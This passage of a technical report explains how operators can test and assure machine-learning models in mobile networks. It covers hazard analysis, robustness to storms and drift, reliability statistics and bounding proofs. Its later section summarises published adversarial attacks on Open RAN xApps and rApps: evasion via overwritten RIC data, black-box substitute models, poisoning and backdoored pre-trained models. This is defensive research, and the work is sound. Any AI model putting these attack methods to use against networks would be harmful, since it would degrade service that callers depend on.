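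The second action can rule out a design before any test. *Design and Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Saving* (2024) describes base-station sleep modes that take between a millisecond and a second or more to enter and leave. The rApp's decision may take much longer. If the rApp receives counters every 15 minutes and waits for two high readings in a row, at least 15 minutes pass between the first high reading and the wake-up command. That design can't meet a three-minute requirement, however good its model is. Catalan-Cid and colleagues also made their rApp wait for stable readings, to keep cells from switching on and off repeatedly. An operator may therefore need a separate trigger that wakes cells in a disaster without this wait.

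Waking a cell can also be dangerous during a power cut, when base stations run on batteries and each extra active cell drains them faster. Analysts therefore have to state the context of each unsafe action, in this case whether the site has mains power.

Analysts can look for causes using the checklist in *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), which includes missing feedback, delays, conflicting commands and changes over time. It also includes a wrong process model, meaning that the controller has incorrect information about the system it controls. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) links many accidents to this cause. At the hospital, the rApp's data might still list a neighbouring cell that engineers had shut down that afternoon.

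STPA doesn't show how often an unsafe action will occur, and it depends on a complete map. If the analysts forget the maintenance team, they will probably miss its conflicts with the rApp. Kim's presentation *STPA to Subsea* favours the method but says only that its scope is "theoretically" wider than FMEA's. Operators need both STPA and FMEA for their top-class models, plus tests to measure how often errors occur.

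### Turning the analysis into tests

ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (TR 103 910, 2025) explains how a risk analysis can guide testing. Germany's telecom regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, helped develop it, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. Machine-learning systems usually lack explicit functional requirements, because developers describe the desired behaviour through examples. The requirements in the STPA table help supply these.

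ETSI recommends using risk both to choose tests and to judge their results. Test effort should be proportional to risk, so the hospital and disaster cases get more testing than ordinary evenings. When testers find an error, the operator considers its possible consequences in deciding whether the model can still be released. The operator may accept occasional slow downloads, but not a loss of coverage at the hospital.

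ETSI points out that one unexpected result doesn't necessarily mean a machine-learning system has failed, because testers have to judge its behaviour statistically. Statistical judgement works for download speeds, but for the hospital a single forbidden sleep command is a failure. The ban therefore belongs in ordinary code outside the model, where engineers can check it directly.

TR 5469 adds four checks on the test data. Applied to late wake-ups, they would mean:

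1. The test set includes disasters.
2. It covers reasonable variations, such as floods, storms and missing counters.
3. It contains enough different examples of each.
4. The model gives stable results for inputs that an expert would treat as the same case.

Retraining a model to fix one problem can create another, because the new training data may change how the model behaves in other situations. An operator that retrains a model to improve its response to floods should also repeat the tests for every other hazard.

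There is little evidence yet on how well this approach works for telecom networks. ETSI acknowledges that few risk-based testing methods deal specifically with machine learning, and some of those come from safety-critical transport applications.

### When the vendor won't reveal its model

A supplier may refuse to disclose a model's code, internal parameters or training data in order to protect its intellectual property. The operator can still assess a good deal without them, provided that the contract gives it:

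- a full list of inputs and possible commands
- the conditions the model was designed for, and its known failures
- a summary of the training data, including which rare events it covers
- a copy to test, with logs of inputs and outputs
- notice before every update, and the right to refuse or reverse it
- a way to limit the model's commands and switch it off

Suppliers can use an existing format for this information. ETSI's *MTS AI Working Group* cites TR 104 119, which gives guidelines for documenting AI-enabled systems.

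With a test copy, engineers can run all three cell-sleep cases without seeing inside the model. They can also use metamorphic testing, in which they change an input and check whether the output changes as it should. For example, if a cell's load rises and nothing else changes, a model that was keeping it awake shouldn't put it to sleep. Engineers don't need to know the best decision for either load to run this test. When an update arrives, they can give the old and new versions the same recorded inputs and investigate where their decisions differ. TR 5469 also mentions RISE, which varies inputs at random to show what influences the output, though it works only for certain kinds of network.

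The test environment can distort the results. In the ONDT experiment, Catalan-Cid and colleagues disregarded several drops in throughput because the emulator itself caused them when it changed the number of active phones. A disaster test depends on a sudden change of this kind, so the operator would have to fix or account for the effect before trusting the result.

All these tests can miss some weaknesses. A model trained on data that an attacker has tampered with may behave normally until it receives a particular input. An operator also cannot reliably tell from outside whether two suppliers use the same underlying model. To investigate either problem, the operator needs answers from the suppliers or an independent examiner with confidential access. If a supplier refuses both, the operator can restrict the model to giving advice or to cells that nobody depends on for emergency coverage.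 If a supplier refuses to announce updates, even a thorough assessment may no longer apply to the version running in the network.

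## How well does a model hold up when network conditions change?

A model can fail without being attacked, because a storm, a broken counter or a popular new phone can make its inputs differ from its training data. Engineers call this distribution shift. To find out how well a model copes, they list the conditions in which it has to work, reproduce the difficult ones and measure how much worse it performs. This works well for problems that occur every week, but less well for those that occur once in ten years, because even an operator with plenty of data has little evidence about them.

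### What the model has to cope with

A model's operating range is the set of conditions under which it must meet its requirements. For example, a model might forecast each cell's load an hour ahead so that other software can reserve capacity. Its range might include loads from 0 to 100% of capacity, counters up to 30 minutes old, up to a fifth of a district's counters missing, and up to two neighbouring sites out of service.

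ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft international standard, calls the range of conditions a model is expected to handle its domain of use. This includes rare events within that range. An operator can therefore make a model look better by defining the domain narrowly. If the domain excludes storms, for example, failures during storms don't count against the model. People need to make emergency calls during storms, so the domain should include them for any model that can affect a critical function.

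No range covers every network condition. Outside its range, a model can still be safe if the system detects unfamiliar inputs and hands over to a person or a simpler method. The draft accepts this as a form of robustness, and testers measure how reliably the system detects such inputs.

Setting limits for one condition at a time can hide gaps in the training data. The data may include many full cells and many missing counters, but no full cell with missing counters. Six conditions, each either normal or extreme, make 64 combinations, and a year of data may contain only a few of them. The draft requires tests of "meaningful combinations" as well as single disturbances. In a telecom network, the combinations to test first are those with a common cause. For example, a storm that cuts the power can also remove counters, disable neighbouring sites and increase phone use.

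### Disturbing the inputs realistically

A common laboratory test adds a little random noise to every input, but networks rarely fail that way. A power cut stops all the counters at a site from reporting, and a broken transport link cuts off data from every site behind it. Deleting 10% of readings at random is a much easier test than deleting all the readings from 10% of sites, because a randomly missing value usually has good readings on either side of it.

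| Disturbance | How to reproduce it | What the load forecast should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing counters | Delete all readings from whole sites | Stay close to the original forecast |
| Delayed measurements | Deliver some readings 15, 30 or 60 minutes late | Stay close to the original forecast |
| Software upgrade | Change a counter's unit or definition partway through | Stay close to the original forecast |
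| New handsets | Train without the newest phones, then test where they are common | Follow the real demand |
| Mass event | Test on matches and festivals left out of training | Rise with the crowd |
| Storm | Combine a surge in demand with dead sites and missing counters | Rise even though some inputs have gone |

The first three rows are measurement faults, which don't change how much capacity people want, so the forecast shouldn't move much. A match or a storm does change demand, so the forecast has to move. The ISO/IEC standards call the first property stability and the second sensitivity, and testing only one can mislead. The model in the earlier storm example that always predicted "no" would be perfectly stable, because nothing could change its answer.

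Measurement faults are easier to study than real changes in network conditions. With metamorphic testing, engineers can corrupt a copy of one hour of recorded data and know that the corruption explains any change in the forecast. They can't observe the same hour both with and without a storm, so they have to compare stormy hours with ordinary ones, which may also differ in season, time of day and the number of people at home.

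To test a model on a new storm or sports match, engineers need to keep the whole event out of the training data. If they assign hours to training and testing at random, the model will be tested on a storm that was partly in its training data.

### How far does the score fall?

The performance drop is the clean score minus the perturbed score. Suppose the score for the load forecaster is the percentage of hours in which it reserved enough capacity. (A second score has to count wasted capacity, or a model could get 100% by reserving everything.) Engineers test 1,000 cells with and without storm conditions, and get these invented results:

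| Region | Cells | Clean score | Storm score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 600 | 98% | 97% | 1 point |
| Suburbs | 300 | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| Coast | 100 | 98% | 68% | 30 points |
| All cells | 1,000 | 98% | 93.8% | 4.2 points |

If the operator allows a drop of 5 points, the model passes on average, but on the coast, where the storm comes ashore, it fails to reserve enough capacity in almost a third of the hours. The ISO/IEC draft requires testers to check each part of the range against its own threshold, which would catch this failure if they treat the coast as a separate part.

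The region with the lowest score may not be the worst, because small samples produce some low scores by chance. A region with a true score of 98% and 200 test hours will score below 96% about once in 50 tests, so an operator that compares 50 such regions should expect about one to score that low. Retesting the lowest-scoring region on fresh data before drawing conclusions guards against this error.

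A poor model can also look robust because its score drops only slightly. If model A falls from 98% to 90% and model B from 85% to 84%, B has the smaller drop, although A scores higher in both conditions. Under the draft, a model would count as robust whenever its drop is below the threshold. For a critical function, the operator should also set a minimum for the perturbed score.

Both numbers need to be set before the test, because after seeing the result it is tempting to decide that 30 points is acceptable on the coast.

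### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The draft is the third part of a series on testing neural networks. Part 1, an overview titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (ISO/IEC, 2021), describes a workflow in which testers state their goals, plan and run the tests, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the model has met the goals. If it hasn't, they go back to whichever step was at fault. Part 1 also sorts methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on data, formal methods prove a property mathematically, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. Each covers only part of robustness, so testers usually combine them.

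Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers formal methods. These methods return a proof, a counterexample or no answer, and they can scale poorly to large neural networks. Most proofs cover small changes to one particular input, so they are more useful for assessing a model's robustness to deliberate manipulation than to a storm that changes hundreds of inputs at once.

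The draft of Part 3, which covers statistical methods, is dated 8 December 2025 and carries a warning not to refer to it as an International Standard. In June 2026, ISO/IEC listed the vote on it as closed and the document as still under development, so the final wording may differ.

Besides the rules on thresholds and regions, the draft covers changes that an operator might not think to test. Moving a model to different hardware can change its numerical precision and therefore its decisions, and the draft requires testers to account for this. A model that keeps learning must pass tests on both old and new data.

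The draft leaves the size of an acceptable drop to whoever sets the threshold, with a written justification. Some of its suggested measures also need caution. For example, it treats low entropy (consistently confident predictions) as a sign of robustness, but a model can be confident and wrong, especially far from its training data.

*Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) screened 886 standards for GuardAI, an EU-funded project on safety-critical AI in drones, vehicles and 5G edge equipment. It selected Parts 1 and 2 for detailed study, which suggests the series is a reasonable starting point for telecoms. It lists Part 1 as optional under the EU's AI Act.

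The series covers only neural networks, but many telecoms forecasting models use other methods, such as combinations of decision trees. The formal methods may not work for those models, but testers can still use performance drops and regional thresholds, which require only the inputs and outputs.

### Four years of drift in one American city

In *LEAF*, Liu, Bronzino and colleagues (2021) measured how well forecasting models held up over time in a live network. Three of the eight researchers worked at Verizon. The team had daily readings of 224 indicators per base station from 4G stations in and around a large American city, from January 2018 to March 2022. The data covered 412 stations throughout the period, and as many as 898 including those added later.

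The researchers forecast six of these indicators 180 days ahead because an operator needs about that long to plan and build extra capacity. They measured the typical error relative to each indicator's range, where zero was perfect and anything below 0.1 was very good.

In the first experiment, models were trained on data up to 1 July 2018 and never updated. For download volume, the error jumped in April 2020, when the pandemic lockdown kept people at home. It came back down later that year, then climbed slowly from March 2021 to a new peak around January 2022. The pattern was the same across four model families and with training data covering anything from one week to a year, so a better algorithm or a longer history would have done little to prevent the drift.

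Regular retraining is the usual remedy. The researchers retrained a decision-tree model at fixed intervals, each time on the latest 14 days of data, and compared its average error with that of a model they never retrained:

| Retraining interval | Download volume | Dropped calls | Gaps in voice traffic | Times retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −40% | +48% | −0.4% | 169 |
| 30 days | −31% | −1% | +3% | 39 |
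| 90 days | −17% | +8% | +42% | 13 |
| 180 days | −12% | −4% | +76% | 6 |
| 365 days | −2% | −6% | +6% | 3 |

Frequent retraining clearly improved forecasts of download volume, which changes fairly smoothly. For dropped calls, weekly retraining made forecasts much worse than not retraining at all. Dropped calls come in bursts, and the latest fortnight may not predict the next half-year well. An operator that retrains all its models every week could therefore be worsening the forecasts that matter most to callers, and would detect this only by testing each indicator separately.

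LEAF, the researchers' own method, retrains the model when a statistical test detects drift. It finds the input values for which the model is least accurate, discards some of the old training data and adds extra examples with those values. For dropped calls at the 412 fixed base stations, LEAF retrained the model 9 times and cut the error by about 4%, while retraining every 30 days took 39 retrainings and raised the error by 2%.

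The researchers say that LEAF consistently beats the alternatives, but their results are more mixed. On the growing network, simply retraining whenever the drift test signaled drift beat the basic version of LEAF on four of the six indicators. A tuned version won on five, but the researchers used the results to pick the best setting for each indicator, which an operator couldn't do in advance.

The errors were also uneven across the city. In early 2022, the worst 5% came mostly from suburban base stations, where people's movements had changed after the winter break. The highest download volumes were outside the range of the training data, even though no base stations had moved. The model made both overestimates, which could lead an operator to build unnecessary equipment, and underestimates, which could leave customers with a congested network, but an average of squared errors treats them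 alike.

LEAF is dated in some respects, because its data end in March 2022 and it studied 4G planning rather than software that changes settings within minutes. Its daily readings would also hide a two-hour cell overload caused by a storm. Its finding that drift differs between indicators is the most likely to still apply.

More recent research has tried to detect drift sooner. Fentazi, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *AIEurolens*, report that drift often degrades 5G forecasts and that existing detectors are too sensitive to noise. *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) describes a forecaster that monitors its own errors. It assumes they are normally distributed while conditions are stable, and switches from gentle to aggressive updates when recent errors deviate too far from that distribution.

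A drift test that treats hourly errors as independent can raise a false alarm. In a simplified example, the error is usually 10 with a standard deviation of 4. If 16 hourly errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 1 (4 divided by the square root of 16), so an average of 13 is three standard errors too high, which is strong evidence of drift. But if all 16 hours belong to one storm, they are closer to a single observation. The standard error is then nearer 4, and an average of 13 is unremarkable.

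### Replay, simulation, shadow running and live trials

Engineers can test a model on recorded data, in a simulated network, alongside the live network, or in a small part of the live network. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular network that engineers keep up to date with that network's layout and current data. In shadow running, the model receives live data and makes decisions, but engineers do not apply them to the network.

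| Method | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed data | How the model would have responded to real past events | How its actions would have changed what happened next |
| Simulator or digital twin | Chains of actions and reactions, and events too dangerous to stage | Anything its builders left out |
| Shadow running | Trouble with live data, such as late counters and new handsets | The effects of its decisions |
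| Limited live trial | Real effects on real users | Events that don't occur during the trial, and effects that appear only at full scale |

Replay takes few resources and is repeatable, which makes it the best way to compare two versions of a model. However, the recorded data doesn't respond to the model's actions. Suppose cells A and B have loads of 90 and 50, and a traffic-steering model moves 20 units from A to B. In a real network, both would then be at 70, but the next reading in the replay is still about 90 and 50 because that is what the counters recorded. The model then moves another 20 units, and the test can't show whether it would have stopped in time in a real network.

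A simulator can respond to the model's actions, and it lets engineers choose when conditions change. *A Model Drift Detection and Adaptation Framework for 5G Core Networks* (2022) controlled the timing of changes in a prototype 5G core, which at first carried traffic from devices that all behaved alike. The researchers then introduced two other kinds of device, one much more different from the originals than the other. In a live network, nobody knows exactly when drift began, but the researchers knew when each new kind of device had arrived, so they could check how the model adapted to it.

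A simulated storm is only as realistic as its builders' assumptions. If they forget that people who lose mobile data start making ordinary calls, the model will pass a test that omits the hardest part of the storm. One check is to calibrate a digital twin on one past storm and see whether it reproduces a different one. The simulator's software can also interfere with the test, as the emulator did in the ONDT experiment.

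Shadow running tests the model on raw network data, which may contain faults that no simulator would have included, such as counters from one supplier arriving 20 minutes late every Monday. But the existing controller still runs the network, so the model encounters only the situations that controller allows. If the old controller never lets a cell exceed 80% load, the test can't show what the new model would do at 95%.

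Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series defines a field trial as a trial in the actual situations for which a system is intended, possibly with a restricted group of users. A trial of a network model is usually restricted to one district. The operator should also measure the surrounding cells, since a model can improve its own cells by pushing traffic onto their neighbours. The operator can also cause some faults deliberately, for example by cutting off a few counters on a quiet night, with other cells ready to take over.

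A successful trial in 50 cells does not show what would happen in 10,000. Restarting 50 cells together has little effect on the core network, but restarting 10,000 might cause a smaller version of AT&T's registration surge. An operator can study the full-scale effect in a simulator and check the simulator against measurements from the trial, but cannot observe that effect directly in a small trial.

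### How many trials without a failure are enough?

If a model fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that keeps this chance at 5% or more is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 decisions, an operator needs about 300,000 decisions without a failure. If one failure occurs, the operator needs about 474,000 decisions in total for the same bound.

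The operator of a large network can collect the 300,000 decisions it needs without testing the model during a rush hour. Ten thousand cells that each decide every 15 minutes make 40,000 decisions an hour, so they reach 300,000 in 7.5 hours. If the operator switched the model on at 10 p.m., it would have enough decisions by 5:30 the next morning.

The calculation is wrong because the decisions aren't independent. All 10,000 cells run the same model, and on a calm night they all face the same easy conditions. If the failures come from regional events, such as storms, power cuts and big sports matches, each event is closer to one trial, however many cells it affects. At one event a day, 300,000 trials would take about 820 years.

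The truth may lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians have a formula for the same problem, which they face when they question several people from one household. If *m* results have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 cells count as about 99. The 7.5 hours then become about a month, or longer because each quarter of an hour is not independent of the last.

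A failure rate of one in 100,000 decisions would allow this network almost ten wrong decisions a day. As with the 99% score, the harm depends on whether the errors cluster, so an operator should state its requirement per event. Showing that the model fails in fewer than one in 100 regional events takes about 300 events, or ten months at one a day. If the requirement concerns severe storms and there are five a year, observing 300 would take 60 years.

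Simulation can shorten the wait for rare failures. Multilevel splitting, a method the ISO/IEC draft mentions, breaks such a failure into steps. Engineers run many simulations, keep those that came closest to failure and start new variations from them. If each of five steps has a one-in-ten chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a one-in-100,000 chance. With 1,000 runs per step, engineers need about 5,000 runs instead of 300,000. The resulting failure rate is for the simulated network, and mistakes in the simulator carry over to it.

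Safety researchers debated this long before operators used machine learning. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could never demonstrate the reliability that life-critical software needs. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously.

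Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of reducing the testing by running several separately written programs and letting them vote. Like duplicate sites that run one model, such programs can fail together, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as before. Two models trained on the same network's data may also fail together.

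In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the problem through what a person should believe after a run of successes. Suppose you start with no idea of the failure rate and treat every value as equally likely. After a time *t*₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After ten quiet months, this estimate gives a 50% chance of another ten, but only about an 8% chance of ten quiet years. You can be confident of a much longer quiet period only if you were already fairly confident before the test began.

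Telecom reliability requirements are milder than those for aircraft, but it is still hard to show that a model meets them. To show that a region will have fewer than one model-caused failure every ten years, an operator needs 30 years without such a failure. Ten operators could pool their records and do this in three years if they all ran the same model in similar networks and their failures were independent. They would also have to leave the model unchanged, because records from before retraining would not count for the retrained model.

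The usual reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Engineers may have good reasons to trust a model before its first trial, such as earlier tests or a limit in ordinary code that blocks its most dangerous commands. Suppose these reasons make them 90% sure that it has no serious flaw. There is a 10% chance that it does, and *x* is the unknown chance that a flawed model gets through *n* events without failing. If the model has just survived *n* events, its chance of failing in the next *n* is

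0.1*x*(1 − *x*) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*)

This is at most about 2.6% for any value of *x*, compared with a 50% risk over the same period for the person who started with no idea. A bad flaw would probably have appeared already, and a mild one will probably stay hidden a while longer.

This supports staged exposure, in which the operator starts with a few cells and expands only after enough difficult events. A model that has gone through 30 regional events without failing has at most a 2.6% chance of failing in the next 30. If the operator instead commits to the next 300 at once, the maximum rises to about 7%. With smaller steps, a hidden flaw will also probably appear while it can affect only one district.

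The argument depends heavily on the engineers' initial 90% confidence, which the trial can't confirm. If they should have been only 50% sure, the ceiling for the next 30 events is 17%. Evidence from one district may also not apply to the next. Thirty events in a city centre are weak evidence of how the model would perform on a coast where the storms are stronger and the cells farther apart.

Staged exposure can justify the next step of a rollout, but it can't establish that a model will fail in fewer than one in 100,000 regional events. For functions that need such assurance, the operator has to rely on hard limits outside the model, such as the ban on putting a hospital's only cell to sleep. For everything else, it needs a way to show that evidence from one version of the model still applies to the next. If it retrains the model every month and can't show that the new version handles the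 same storms as well as the old one, it will never have more than a month's experience with the version in use.

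## How far can a manipulated input mislead a model, and can the damage be bounded?

Attackers look for a model's weak points, so even a long record of ordinary events, such as storms, is weak evidence of how the model would respond to deliberately falsified data. Attacks and proofs provide better evidence. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, and a proof shows that it is no worse than a stated limit.

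Suppose a model controls ten cells. Testers find an input within a certain range that tricks it into switching off three of them, and a proof shows that no input in that range can make it switch off more than seven. The worst case within that range is somewhere between three and seven. A better attack might raise the lower figure, and a better proof might reduce the upper one. A failed attack changes neither, because a more skilled attacker might have succeeded.

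### Who could manipulate a model

NIST, the American standards institute, classifies attacks on AI in *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) applies NIST's five categories to telecom networks. Three of them, evasion, poisoning and supply-chain compromise, can cause any kind of network model to make wrong decisions. The other two are extracting private data from a model and hiding instructions in the text an AI agent reads.

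In an evasion attack, an attacker manipulates a deployed model's inputs. ETSI warns, for example, that false data could make a model hand phones over to worse cells. The effect usually ends soon after the manipulation stops.

A poisoning attack manipulates the training data or the training process, so the fault persists until someone replaces the model. One of ETSI's examples is an anomaly detector whose training data label a certain malicious pattern as harmless. The detector works well on everything else, so it can pass ordinary tests, but it misses that pattern every time.

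In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with the data, the model or its supporting software before the operator receives it. This may create a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. ETSI describes a load-balancing model that overloads certain cells when it receives the trigger. According to *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), individual operators can't afford to keep training the best xApp models, and a market for pre-trained ones is growing. A single compromised product could therefore reach many networks.

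| Who | What they can reach | Most plausible attack | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's device | Its own reports and radio signal | Evasion, or poisoning if the model retrains on live data | One phone supplies little of a cell's data |
| A third-party application | Data that applications on a RIC share | Evasion | Read-only permissions |
| A vendor | The model, its training data and updates | Supply-chain compromise | The operator's own tests |
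| An insider | Whatever their account permits | Any of the three | Logs, and approval by a second person |

How far one phone can mislead a model depends on how the model uses the phone's reports. If the model receives the average signal quality reported by 100 phones on a scale from 0 to 1, one false report can shift that average by at most 0.01, and ten can shift it by at most 0.1. If the model instead reacts to the worst single report, one false report can set that value to 0.

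### Three experiments on Open RAN applications

The best-documented attacks on Open RAN models come from three studies published between 2023 and 2025. The studies aren't fully independent, because Vijay Shah co-wrote all three and each tested an xApp that detects radio interference. In each study, a malicious application changed data that the xApp was about to read. This is an evasion attack because the model was already trained, though some of the researchers call it data poisoning.

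Sapavath, Kim and colleagues made the first such attempt in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023). They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model, which classified images of radio signals. Changing each pixel by up to 4% reduced the model's accuracy on simulated signals from 99.9% to zero. The xApp ran on a laboratory RIC, but the mobile network was simulated. The simulated network's capacity fell because the base station applied the wrong countermeasures. The researchers did not test any defences.

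A year later, *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack with real radio signals. The laboratory network had one base station, one user device and a jammer. When the xApp detected jamming, the base station adapted the transmission settings to the conditions. Otherwise it used the fastest settings available. The attack hid the jammer from the xApp, so the device kept transmitting too fast for the conditions. More data blocks arrived with errors, and throughput fell.

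The attacker again had full knowledge of the model. Accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for the version of the xApp that used images, and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the version that used performance counters. The researchers then tried defensive distillation, in which a second model learns from the probabilities that the first assigns to each answer, not just from the correct answers. This raised accuracy under attack to 96% for the image version and 98.3% for the counter version.

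*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the model. The attacker sees only the inputs and the resulting decisions, trains a copy of the model on them, and uses the copy to find misleading changes to the inputs. The team attacked the interference xApp on a similar laboratory network and a power-saving rApp that used 40 days of load data from a real city. For the rApp, they measured the effect on service in an emulator.

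| Study | Attacker's knowledge | Effect on the model | Effect on the network | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapavath and colleagues, xApp | Complete | Accuracy from 99.9% to 0% | Lower capacity, more lost bits (simulated) | None tested |
| Chiejina and colleagues, xApp | Complete | Accuracy from 98% to 0% and from 97.9% to 3.7% | Lower throughput, more errors | Distillation restored 96% and 98.3% |
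| Gajjar and colleagues, xApp | Inputs and decisions | Accuracy down to 37% | Lower throughput, more errors | Distillation and adversarial training both failed against larger changes |
| Gajjar and colleagues, rApp | Inputs and decisions | 69% of attempts produced the command the attacker wanted | Throughput fell when two of six capacity cells went off at a busy time (emulated) | Much the same |

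The 2025 attack assumes the attacker knows less, but it needs much larger changes to the input. The earlier attacks used changes of 0.04 and 0.1. On the same scale, the xApp in the 2025 attack was still right 98.8% of the time after a change of 0.1, and its accuracy fell to 37% only at 0.5. If inputs run from 0 to 1, as is common, a change of 0.5 could turn a load reading of 30% into 80%. An operator could catch many such jumps by comparing each reading with the previous one or with those from neighbouring cells.

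An attacker who knows a model's design can do much more damage. Gajjar and colleagues used a substitute model to tailor a change of 0.1 to each input. The target model's accuracy fell to 22% when the substitute had the same design, but only to between 71% and 97% when it had one of four other designs. Keeping the design secret therefore gives some protection, but less if suppliers build their products on well-known published designs.

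Speed also limits the attacker. Calculating a tailored change took 1.4 to 4 seconds, depending on the copy, but the xApp had to decide in under a second, so the attack missed 64.5% to 87.5% of the images. The researchers avoided this delay by preparing one change in advance that works on most inputs. They did the same for the rApp, because tailoring changes to 500 inputs took half an hour and a large network has thousands of cells.

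### Why the defence stopped working

Many attacks make small changes to an input and build on whichever ones push the model towards a wrong answer. Distillation flattens the model's response, so small changes give these attacks little guidance, but the weak points remain. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed this for image classifiers in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), where their attacks defeated distillation. Gajjar and colleagues believe their attack succeeded for a related reason, which is that it looked for weak points in an accurate copy of the model and so wasn't hindered by the original's flattened response.

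Adversarial training adds manipulated examples, with the correct answers, to the training data. Chiejina and colleagues (2024) found it less effective than distillation, but Gajjar and colleagues (2025) found the opposite, probably because Chiejina's team trained on only one small size of change, 0.02, while Gajjar's team used seven sizes up to 0.5. Even then, the defence failed once the average change reached 0.35. Gajjar's team had also generated its training examples with the same kind of copy of the model that its attacker used, which real defenders couldn't count on.

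ETSI recommends training with manipulated examples for several telecom uses, and the experiments suggest that this forces an attacker to make larger changes to the input. However, the experiments don't show a limit to the damage. A score of 98.3% under attack applies only to the attacks the researchers tried.

### How realistic is the assumed access?

All three experiments depend on an application that can overwrite data used by another application. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption, citing a study by the security working group of the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the Open RAN specifications. The study found that the RIC databases lacked authentication or authorisation.

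The specifications have since become stricter. According to Gajjar and colleagues, the faster RIC must now check an xApp's identity before giving it access to shared data, and operators can limit each application to the data it needs. On a well-configured platform, the attacker would need excessive permissions, stolen credentials or a flaw in the software. These are plausible, as *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) cites tests in which policy servers, including those of two open-source RIC projects, often didn't support standard encryption and authorisation.

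Checks before installation can also miss a malicious application. A digital signature proves who supplied the software and that nobody has altered it since, but the supplier may have included harmful code that stays dormant until later. Gajjar and colleagues compare this to phone app stores, where malicious apps get past the checks despite years of effort. They add that most RIC platforms don't monitor how running applications behave.

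An attacker with enough access may not need to fool a model. Dayaratne and colleagues describe how a malicious xApp could shut down base-station components through an unencrypted management link. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* describes another attack, which diverts users' traffic to a dead end. Fooling the model matters most when an attacker can write data but can't send commands, because the misled model sends the commands instead.

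Operators can therefore prevent many of these attacks without changing the model. If only the software that collects a measurement may write it to the database, a malicious xApp can't falsify it there. This doesn't stop phones from sending false reports or outside suppliers from providing false data. Operators need defences against both kinds of attacker, but *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) finds that security xApps have concentrated on threats from phones rather than threats to the RIC itself.

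The experiments show that the models are easy to mislead once an attacker has write access. None of the three teams tested a commercial network, so the experiments don't show how often attackers could get that access in one.

### Proving a limit for one decision

A proof starts with an assumption about how far an attacker can change the inputs. The simplest method, interval propagation, replaces each input with the range of values it could take and calculates the range of possible outputs.

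Take a single artificial neuron that scores whether a cell should go to sleep. Its inputs are *x*₁, the spare capacity in neighbouring cells, and *x*₂, the cell's own load, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.5)

where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network switches the cell off if the score reaches 0.6.

The true readings are *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.3, which give a score of 0.2. If an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1, *x*₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and *x*₂ in [0.2, 0.4]. The calculation is then:

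1. 2*x*₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. Subtracting *x*₂ gives a lowest value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and a highest of 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0.
3. Subtracting 0.5 gives a range from −0.1 to 0.5.
4. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the score lies in [0, 0.5].

The score can't reach 0.6, so no manipulation within these ranges can switch the cell off. Four lines of arithmetic prove this for every combination of readings in the ranges, which no number of tests could do. But the result assumes that an attacker can change each reading by at most 0.1. Changing both by 0.134 can push the score just above 0.6.

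For this neuron, the upper limit is exact, because *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.2 produce 0.5. In larger networks, the calculated ranges are usually too wide. Suppose two neurons pass on *x*₁ and a third subtracts one output from the other. The answer is always zero, but interval propagation treats the two outputs as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, these errors can grow until the limit is useless, so a failed proof doesn't mean the model is unsafe.

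Exact methods avoid this problem by considering both cases for each ReLU, zero output and positive output. The counter-based interference xApp has only 6,546 parameters and 112 ReLU neurons, but those neurons allow up to 2¹¹² (about 5 × 10³³) combinations. Good solvers can rule out most combinations in large groups, so small networks are often manageable. The image-based version of the xApp has 25 times as many parameters, and exact proofs for language models with billions of parameters are far from feasible.

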